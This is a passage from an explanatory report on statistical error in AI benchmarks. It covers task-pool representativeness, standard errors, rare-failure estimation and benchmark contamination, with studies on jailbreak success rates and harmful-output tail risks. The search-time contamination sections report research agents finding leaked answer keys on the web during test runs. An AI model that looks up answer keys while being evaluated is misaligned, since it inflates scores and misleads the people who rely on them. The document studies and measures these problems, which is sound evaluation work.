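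Across all 43 benchmarks, the imbalance was larger. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management and legal work are also highly digital (88% and 70% by the researchers' measure), but made up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the tasks. Interpersonal skills, which most jobs need, were largely absent. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers favour areas where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. If those are also the areas where models do best, scores across these benchmarks will overstate what models can do at work.

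A perfect sample of the economy would still be the wrong task pool for some purposes. *JobBench* (2026) criticises GDPval and similar tests for selecting work by its economic value, which suits questions about replacing workers. Its own tasks are based on surveys of what workers would like to delegate. The two benchmarks have different target populations, so a model could score differently on them without either benchmark being biased.

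### Remedies and their limits

An evaluator who finds a mismatch has four main ways to deal with it.

| Remedy | What the evaluator does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability sampling from logs | Gives every recorded request a known, nonzero chance of selection | The product is new, its users are changing, or the failure is very rare |
| Stratification | Divides the target into groups and collects tasks for each | The groups don't differ in difficulty, or nobody can write gradable tasks for one of them |
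| Reweighting by use | Scores each group separately and averages by its share of real use | A group has no tasks, or its tasks are unlike the real ones |
| Stated exclusions | Limits the claim to the kinds of task in the pool | The decision depends on the excluded tasks |

Sampling from logs is the most direct remedy, because the tasks come from the target itself or something close to it. A later section covers tests built from production conversations, which use the same source. Requests don't need equal chances of selection. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 requests and an automatic filter flags 2,000 of them. The developer picks 500 flagged and 500 unflagged requests at random, and reviewers find policy violations in 100 of the flagged requests and 5 of the unflagged ones. The raw rate in the sample is 10.5%. Weighting each request by the inverse of its chance of selection gives 0.02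 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%. If the reviewers had looked only at flagged requests or complaints, as often happens, no weighting would have let them estimate the rate among the other 98,000.

Even a proper random sample can miss the failures that matter most if they are rare. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 has about a 99% chance of containing no example of it.

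Stratification works without logs if the evaluator has some other description of the target. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) used O\*NET to identify the skills involved in 287 computer-related occupations, assembled tasks for each skill, and calculated what share of employment those tasks covered. But groups are only useful if they separate tasks that are easy for a model from those that are hard. Task length is an obvious way to group tasks, but it separates them unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the systems barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Correcting the balance between 3-minute and 20-minute tasks would therefore hardly change a score, whereas adding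 five-hour tasks could change it a lot. Reporting a separate score for each group creates a problem of small samples, which the next section covers.

Reweighting by use requires no new tasks. In the example of the company's 400 tasks, giving each kind of task half the weight lowers the score from 78% to the correct 67.5%. It also makes the estimate less precise, because 80 tasks now carry as much weight as the other 320. In Meng's version of the identity for weighted averages, unequal weights multiply the error by an extra factor, about 1.25 here if the tasks are a tiny fraction of the target. Weighting then reduces the error only if it shrinks the correlation between selection and outcome by more than a fifth.

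Weighting also relies on the tasks within each group being typical of that group. If the pool's multi-file changes all come from tidy open-source projects and the company's code is old and poorly documented, the result will be wrong even with the right weights. The evaluator must also decide whether to measure use by requests, working hours or wages, since the shares can differ widely. The weights themselves are estimates too, and a 2007 article by Andrew Gelman, cited by Meng, calls survey weighting "a mess".

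Stating what the task pool excludes narrows the target, which removes the bias from the claim without changing the score. Yu and colleagues recommend stating openly when a jailbreak benchmark omits multi-turn manipulation. The company in the example could report that its assistant fixes 85% of short bugs and make no claim about larger changes. That report would be honest, but of little help to someone buying the assistant to make larger changes.

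### Tests that should not be representative

People who test for dangerous capabilities may object that representativeness is the wrong goal. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, seek out situations that hardly ever occur in ordinary use. They would waste nearly all of their effort testing a random sample of everyday requests.

A task pool doesn't need to represent the target when the goal is to find failures. If a model completes a dangerous task once, under conditions that an attacker could reproduce, it is capable of that task, however unusual the prompt was. Coverage error can't distort this finding, because the claim is that a failure exists and no average is being estimated.

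The objection no longer holds when someone turns the results into a rate. Suppose red-teamers keep the 200 prompts that worked best against an earlier model, and 30% of them work against a new one. The 30% describes only those 200 prompts, not the chance that a real-world attack will succeed, let alone the chance that a conversation will cause harm. The team could change the figure by keeping different prompts. Comparisons between models can also mislead, because prompts found by attacking one model tend to make it look worse than its rivals. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend calling such figures observed frequencies, not probabilities.

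Coverage also matters when red-teamers find nothing, because their failure to break a model is evidence only about the kinds of attack they tried. The report should list those kinds, along with any others they considered but left out.

To get a rate as well, an evaluator can oversample suspicious requests from the logs, as in the example of the filter, as long as every other request still has some chance of being selected. This doesn't work for a kind of misuse that has never appeared in the logs. The evaluator then has to assume how common it will become, and the error budget should include a range of assumptions instead of a single figure.

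## Calculating the error from testing a sample of tasks

A score has sampling error even when the task pool matches its target. Sampling error is the easiest part of an error budget to calculate, but evaluators often understate it, usually by counting the wrong units as the sample size.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Score each item 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and call the model's true pass rate $p$. A score lies $1-p$ above the mean with probability $p$, and $p$ below it otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed pass rate and the true one:

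$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 198 items and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.6 points, on either side of the pass rate.

The variance of 0.16 has two parts. The between-item variance, $\sigma_b^2$, arises because some items are harder for the model than others. The within-item variance, $\sigma_w^2$, arises because the model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. If the evaluator runs each of the $n$ items $R$ times, the extra runs average out only the second part:

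$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nR}$$

Suppose $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.11, $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.05 and $R$ is 10. For a claim about similar items in general, the variance is 0.11/198 + 0.05/1,980, so the standard error is 2.4 points. A claim about the fixed benchmark has no sampling error, so the first term disappears and the standard error is √(0.05/1,980), or 0.5 points.

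| Design | Standard error for similar items in general | Standard error for the design's own fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| 198 items, 1 run each | 2.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 198 items, 10 runs each | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 396 items, 5 runs each | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,980 items, 1 run each | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

Unlimited runs on the same 198 items would still leave 2.4 points of error in the general claim. Evaluators often mistakenly put all 1,980 runs into the first formula as if each were a separate item. The result, 0.9 points, is much too small for the general claim and too large for the fixed benchmark. Evaluators should average the runs for each item, then divide the standard deviation of the 198 averages by √198.

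Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this split for language models at a time when few published scores had error bars. Miller also warned against removing the within-item variance by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. In one of the paper's examples, success rates on true/false items are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so $\sigma_b^2$ is 1/12 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always passes or always fails each item, and $\sigma_b^2$ rises to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is still 1/4, but extra runs can no longer reduce it. The change can also bias the score, which rises from 67% to 75% in a second example.

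### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. But many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or many tasks from one software project. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so another question about the same passage adds less information than a question about a new one.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

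$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of items per group and $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variance that lies between groups. With 500 items in groups of 5 and $\rho$ = 0.4, the design effect is 2.6, so the 500 items give the same precision as about 192 independent items. If $\rho$ were 1, they would give the same precision as 100 independent items, one per group.

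An evaluator can also calculate a clustered standard error directly from the results. Subtract the overall mean $\bar{s}$ from every score, add up the differences within each group, square each group's total, and add the squares:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}} \Big(\sum_{\text{items}} (s - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Miller compared the clustered standard error with the simple one on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large, so the questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics problems into several languages, it was 1.9 times as large.

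Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups to be accurate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems, one from each of 100 templates, had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about half the time. Resampling whole templates, a method related to clustered standard errors, raised that to 85%.

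Even a weak correlation between tasks in the same group matters when the groups are large. In SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that the project typically explained about 3% of the variance. Yet taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Resampling the two projects gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time, because one or two projects can't show how much projects differ.

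The remedy is to take $\rho$ from earlier results. When Qiu estimated it from a few other systems' public results and widened the simple intervals by the square root of the design effect, coverage on SWE-bench returned to 94–95%. The same correction worked for single-attempt scores on GSM-Symbolic, but not for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%. The textbook formula also underestimated by 13–21% how much concentrating the GSM-Symbolic sample would increase the variation between samples, because the spread-out samples used up much of a small pool, so they varied unusually little.

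### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models take the same items, the evaluator should subtract their scores item by item and calculate the standard error of the differences. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so part of the between-item variance cancels:

$$\text{variance of the difference} = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

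Suppose model A passes 248 of 400 tasks (62%) and model B passes 232 (58%). If the evaluator treats the scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a 4-point lead could easily be chance. But suppose the item-level results show that A alone passes 34 tasks, B alone passes 18, and the models agree on the other 348. The paired standard error is then 1.8 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. Nobody else can make this calculation if developers publish only total scores.

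The same reasoning shows how many items a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/R_A + \sigma_B^2/R_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across items, of the gap between the two models' true success rates. The other two terms are each model's within-item variance divided by its number of runs per item. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items if $\omega^2$ = 1/9 and there is no within-item variance. (The correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes between the models implies $\omega^2$ = 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 items.) In a second example, with 198 items and some within-item variance, increasing the runs per item from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7 or 8,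 which is still larger than many of the differences that developers advertise.

### Why the usual interval fails for small tests

The "±1.96 standard errors" rule relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied to Miller and others with a paper titled *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*.

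The failure is easiest to see at the extremes. If a model passes all 20 items, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. The Wilson interval avoids both results by asking which true pass rates are compatible with the observed one, and calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed rate:

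$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

It gives 84–100% for 20 passes out of 20, and 76–99% for 19.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known true pass rates. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller tests. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating all pass rates as equally likely. The usual formulas for grouped items and paired comparisons also failed on small samples, and the researchers recommend Bayesian models that represent the grouping or pairing.

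They don't dispute that the standard formula works with thousands of items. For 198 independent items at 80%, the two methods give intervals that differ by only about half a percentage point at each end. The choice of method matters much more for a 20-item test of a dangerous capability, or for any behaviour with a rate close to zero.

### What the intervals on a leaderboard leave out

Many published confidence intervals cover only the within-item variance. Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports that the agent benchmarks MLE-bench and PaperBench give the standard error across repeated runs. OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem to calculate the intervals in its system cards, and acknowledges that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

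Messing tested the consequences on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes as 89 hard tasks in computer terminals, inspired by real work. The data covered 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses. The leaderboard's own intervals, based on reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other by score. Messing's intervals also include the variation between tasks and between harnesses, and they separated none of the pairs.

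The leaderboard's intervals are valid for claims about those 89 tasks under that harness. But few readers care only about those tasks, and at a pass rate of 60%, one run of 89 tasks estimates the pass rate on similar tasks in general with a standard error of about 5 points. Models with adjacent ranks are the hardest to tell apart, so the result doesn't mean that the top model is no better than the bottom one.

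*Terminal Bench Leaderboard Rankings Luck or Skill*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar conclusion from 52,104 trials. Agents were fairly consistent when they repeated a task, but the benchmark had too few tasks to tell many of the agents apart. Treating every trial as independent would have made the intervals half as wide. The task list can also change between versions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks and changed 19 others, which changes the quantity being estimated.

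### Estimating rare behaviour

Alignment tests often end with no failures. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$. A model with no failures in 300 trials could therefore still fail about 1% of the time, which would be 10,000 failures a day at a million requests a day.

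The trials must be independent draws from the target population. If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios run ten times each, the test could miss a kind of scenario that always causes failure and makes up nearly 10% of that population.

Testing a larger sample requires the fewest assumptions, but it quickly becomes expensive. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 random trials without a failure.

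**Oversampling** likely failures and correcting with inverse-probability weights, as in the earlier request filter example, requires every case to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses this approach to estimate the share of daily views that go to posts violating a policy. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, and a language model labels the sampled posts. For three policies, this sampling method yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations as selection by views alone, with the same number of labels.

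The effect of oversampling on precision depends on the quality of the risk score. In the filter example, 2,000 of 100,000 requests are flagged, and the violation rate is 20% among flagged requests and 1% among the rest. Checking 500 requests from each group gives a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,000 would give a slightly smaller error, 0.37 points, because most violations are among the unflagged requests, and when only 500 of those are checked, each violation found counts for 196 requests. If the rates were instead 60% and 0.1%, oversampling would reduce the standard error from 0.36 to 0.15 points.

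For very rare violations, Dobi and colleagues also pool the results by week, which divides the standard error by √7 if the daily errors are independent. They report that inconsistent labelling and shifts in topic often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and more labels won't remove the variation from those two sources.

Importance sampling applies the same weighting to a model's outputs. The evaluator samples from a modified version of the model that produces the behaviour more often, then weights each output by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The modified version must be able to produce every relevant output that the original can. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also showed that sampling one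 response per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

**Extrapolation** estimates the probability of failures too rare to appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test query produces the behaviour. They then transform the ten highest probabilities, fit a line to them, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. In effect, they assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by a constant factor, where $p$ is the worst query's failure probability. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The factor is 0.75, so the worst in 100,000 would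 have a failure probability of about 2%.

This method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and that the pattern in the tail continues beyond the data. When Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The first assumption held in these tests because the new queries came from the same generator, but it may not hold for a developer whose users change their behaviour after release.

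*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with a different kind of extrapolation, based on a small model's internal activity. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary random sampling. Evaluators must also choose how to score such estimates, because an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate can waste auditing effort (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

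### Scores for many subgroups

An overall score can hide poor results on one type of task or for one group of users. Reporting each subgroup separately solves that problem but leaves few items in each. The basic method is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which applies the inverse-probability weights within a subgroup:

$$\hat{\theta}_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_{ij}}{\pi_{ij}}$$

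Here $N_i$ is the number of items in subgroup $i$, $y_{ij}$ is the score on item $j$, and $\pi_{ij}$ is that item's chance of selection. The estimate is unbiased over repeated samples, but with 27 items and a pass rate near 50%, its standard error is almost 10 percentage points.

Fay-Herriot smoothing, which statisticians developed for small areas in surveys, combines each direct estimate with a prediction from a regression across all subgroups:

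$$\text{smoothed estimate} = \gamma_i \hat{\theta}_i + (1-\gamma_i) \times \text{prediction}_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the sampling variance of the direct estimate, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true subgroup rates around their predictions. Suppose $\sigma$ is 5 points, and a subgroup has a direct estimate of 50% and a prediction of 70%. If the direct estimate has a standard error of 10 points, its weight is 0.2 and the smoothed estimate is 66%. If the standard error is 2 points, the weight is 0.86 and the smoothed estimate is about 53%.

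In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker sampled 10% of one model's answers to 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, about 27 per type, and compared the estimates for each type with the full results. The Horvitz-Thompson estimates had a root mean square error of 8.2 points. Smoothing towards a common average barely improved on that. The error fell to 5.9 points when they used the number of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and grouped related question types together. Most of the gain came from the earlier models' results.

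Kawano and colleagues used the PRISM conversations to estimate users' average satisfaction in 63 subgroups, each combining one model with one type of conversation. In the quarter of subgroups with the least precise direct estimates, smoothing reduced the average width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7 on the 100-point scale. The inputs included scores from a language-model judge, incorporated through prediction-powered inference, and conversation features such as response length.

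Smoothing reduces the average error across subgroups by accepting some bias in each one. If a model behaves badly with one small group of users for a reason the regression doesn't include, smoothing pulls that group's estimate towards the others and can hide the problem. Intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time on average across subgroups can still miss it for that group. An evaluator looking for such failures should report the direct estimate alongside the smoothed one, and collect more items wherever the two disagree.

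## Measuring the effect of leaked tasks and answers

Collecting more items reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the model has already seen the answers. Test material can reach a model by several routes:

- The training data contain the items themselves. Many programming tests take their bugs and fixes from public code repositories, which developers also use for training.
- The training data contain near-copies, such as paraphrases, forum discussions or answers from another model. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, point out that removing exact duplicates can leave all of these in place.
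- The developer trains the model on exercises that resemble the test. This falls outside the strict definition of contamination, because the model sees no actual items, but it can still raise the score by more than it raises performance on the target population.
- An agent with web access finds the answer during its run.

### Why leaks cause bias

The effect on a score depends on how many items leaked and how much the leaks helped:

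$$\text{contamination bias} = \text{share of items exposed} \times \text{average gain on exposed items}$$

Suppose a model has seen 30% of 400 tasks. It would pass 60% of the tasks it has seen unaided, but it passes 90% of them with the help of memory, so its overall score is too high by 0.3 × 30 = 9 percentage points. Adding tasks from the same pool won't reduce this bias, because the model will have seen about 30% of those too. Repeating the runs won't reduce it either, because the model has the same memory each time. Web search adds some variance, since an agent may find an answer in one run and miss it in the next.

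The bias also differs between models, so it doesn't cancel when an evaluator compares them. The test is more likely to be in the training data of a model with a later cutoff, and some developers filter their data more carefully than others. Leaks can also raise a strong model's score by less, because a model that would pass 95% of the exposed tasks without the leak can gain at most 5 percentage points on them.

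Leaked test questions don't always inflate a score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that between 1% and 47% of the questions in each of six multiple-choice benchmarks had leaked. Models generally did much better on leaked questions in ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common-sense sentence completion), but leaks made little difference in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

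### The matched-set estimate

The most direct way to measure the bias is to write new items of equal difficulty and see whether scores fall. Since nobody can match difficulty exactly, the evaluator also tests a model that can't have seen the old items, and subtracts its gap:

$$\text{excess gap} = (\text{old}_A - \text{new}_A) - (\text{old}_U - \text{new}_U)$$

Suppose the suspected model, $A$, scores 85% on the old set and 78% on the new one, while the unexposed model, $U$, scores 70% and 67%. $U$'s 3-point gap suggests that the new items are slightly harder. $A$'s gap is 7 points, which exceeds $U$'s by 4 points.

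As in the earlier paired comparison, let $d$ be the difference between the two models' scores on an item. The variance of the excess gap is then $\text{Var}(d_{\text{old}})/n_{\text{old}} + \text{Var}(d_{\text{new}})/n_{\text{new}}$. The table assumes one run per item and, in its last two columns, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item scores.

| Items in each set | Standard error if the models' scores are uncorrelated | Standard error with correlation 0.5 | 95% interval for the excess, with correlation 0.5 |
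|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.0 points | 4.3 points | −4.5 to 12.5 points |
| 400 | 4.3 points | 3.0 points | −2.0 to 10.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points | 0.2 to 7.8 points |
| 4,000 | 1.4 points | 1.0 points | 2.1 to 5.9 points |

With 1,000 old items but only 100 new ones, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the cost of writing new items usually limits precision.

The subtraction assumes that harder items would lower both models' scores by the same number of points. If they instead reduced both models' odds of success by the same proportion, A would lose only 1.9 points to the extra difficulty, and the excess would be 5.1 points. The choice of assumption matters less when the unexposed model is closer to A in ability. When an evaluator compares several suspect models with a single unexposed one, any error in the difficulty adjustment shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

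### GSM1k

The best-known matched set is GSM1k, from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built it to mirror GSM8k, a 2021 set of school mathematics problems. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, aiming for the same number of solution steps as in GSM8k. After checking the answers, the researchers discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 problems.

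They then checked the match in three ways. People who looked for the one new problem among four old ones found it 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k, scored about the same on both sets. This last check is weak because both models are poor at mathematics and could score about the same even if one set were harder.

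The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. If both sets had 1,205 problems and a model scored about 75%, the standard error of its gap would be about 1.8 points, so chance can't plausibly explain an 8-point drop, though it could explain many of the smaller ones. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to have larger gaps, as they would if they had memorised some of it.

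Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Either their developers had kept GSM8k out of the training data, or the models could solve such problems without having memorized them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have kept the benchmark out of just one model's training data. Even the models with large drops did not depend on memorization alone, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

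### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

By 2026 the main concern had moved to programming tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February. Besides faulty test programs, which a later section covers, OpenAI found that tasks or answers had leaked to every leading model it examined. For each task, it gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns to elicit details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did both for one task when given only its ID.

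GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1. These examples prove exposure, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points the exposure added to the scores.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) treated a task as exposed if a model had trained on the task's repository and the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. It then recalculated leaderboard scores without the exposed tasks. For the ten top submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the overall success rate fell by at most 11.8% of its original value. On tasks that take a person one to four hours, it fell by more than 20%. The overall drop for the best submissions shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025.

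However, the remaining tasks are ones whose fixes had disappeared from the code or changed beyond recognition by the cutoff, and such tasks may be harder. Stronger models would then show smaller drops even if nothing had leaked. Testing an unexposed model on both groups of tasks would help to separate the effect of leakage from that of difficulty.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of the tasks but not their substance. They reworded each problem, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. For instance, a class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.

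| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

For the three models tested on all 500 tasks, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the problem lowered them by at most 2 points. To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, the researchers applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise.

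That control supports their explanation, but it is small. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would have been only 4 or 5 tasks out of 110, and random variation could mask a loss that small.

Whether the whole drop is bias also depends on the estimand. A model that is familiar with Django, a popular web framework, helps people who work on Django. Part of that familiarity is real skill if the score is meant to estimate performance on well-known open-source projects, but all of it is bias if the score is meant to estimate performance on a company's private code.

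### Answers found during a run

Agents that search the web can find the answer key while they work, which Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) called search-time contamination. Their paper, *Search-Time Data Contamination*, reports that on three benchmarks, agents found datasets with the correct answers on the hosting site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell after the researchers blocked the site. By the formula above, leaks on 3% of questions can add at most 3 points to the overall score.

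In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond dataset sites to exam forums and question banks. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source research agent, on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer outright for 24% of the questions. Their figures imply that it got about 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the rest. If the leaked questions were no easier than the others, the leaks added about 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 percentage points to its score.

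The largest reported effect is about 4 points, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. This matches the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions for which its searches returned no suspicious web page (20.8%). But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, and excluding those lowers its score by just 1.5 points.

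A model can find leaked answers to many test questions and score almost no higher as a result. On 100 questions from MedQA, a US medical exam, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so leaked answers and legitimate searching together added only 2 points.

Evaluators can block known sites, restrict agents to a fixed collection of documents, or inspect the search records afterwards. None of these measures affects what a model learned in training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of another programming benchmark, stops agents from looking up fixes during a run but acknowledges that models may have memorised them.

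### What detection methods miss

Matched sets are expensive, so evaluators often look for direct signs of a leak instead.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Searches training data or the web for the item's wording | Paraphrases, and training data that the developer keeps private |
| Likelihood-based tests | Check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to an item | Small edits to code, and many leaks in reasoning models |
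| Canary strings | Put a unique string in the test files, so that developers can filter them out or see whether a model can complete it | Copies without the string |
| Recall probes | Ask the model for details that the prompt leaves out | Knowledge that improves answers but that the model doesn't recite |
| Perturbed items | Reword or disguise items and see whether the score falls | Solutions that still work after the change |

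Researchers usually rate these methods by the chance that a randomly chosen leaked item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues tried four likelihood-based tests on three open models with known training data, and the tests typically scored about 50% on leaked bug fixes. The fix for one task changes a single value in one line, and the tests gave nearly the same result with and without that change. Wu and colleagues' own method, which uses the code's public history, scored about 90%.

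Leaks are even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, leaked half the questions from six benchmarks into a small model's training, along with worked answers from a stronger model. This raised the model's average score by 8.8 points. At first, the best of ten detection methods had a rating of 89%, and several simpler ones averaged about 73%. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, using only clean questions. The ratings fell, and after 156 steps the simpler methods were close to guessing. The model still scored about 5 points more than one trained through the same stages without the leak, so it kept most of the benefit.

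They traced this effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can move the model. When they removed clipping, detection hardly got worse.

In another experiment, the researchers trained finished reasoning models on leaked questions and worked answers in a last training step. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet almost every detection method did little better than guessing. The contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions that had not been leaked, so the leaked ones no longer stood out. This suggests that part of the gain from a leak may come from familiarity with the type of question, which a search for memorised items would not detect.

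Recall probes need a comparison group. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding by Liang and colleagues that models gave the correct file paths up to 76% of the time for training material and up to 53% of the time for outside material, so many paths are evidently easy to guess.

According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic excluded tasks that showed signs of memorisation when it reported the scores of its Opus 4.7 model on three versions of SWE-bench. Excluding them probably removes some bias, but it also changes the list of tasks and therefore the estimand. Screening for answers close to the original fix may also flag easy tasks with only one obvious solution.

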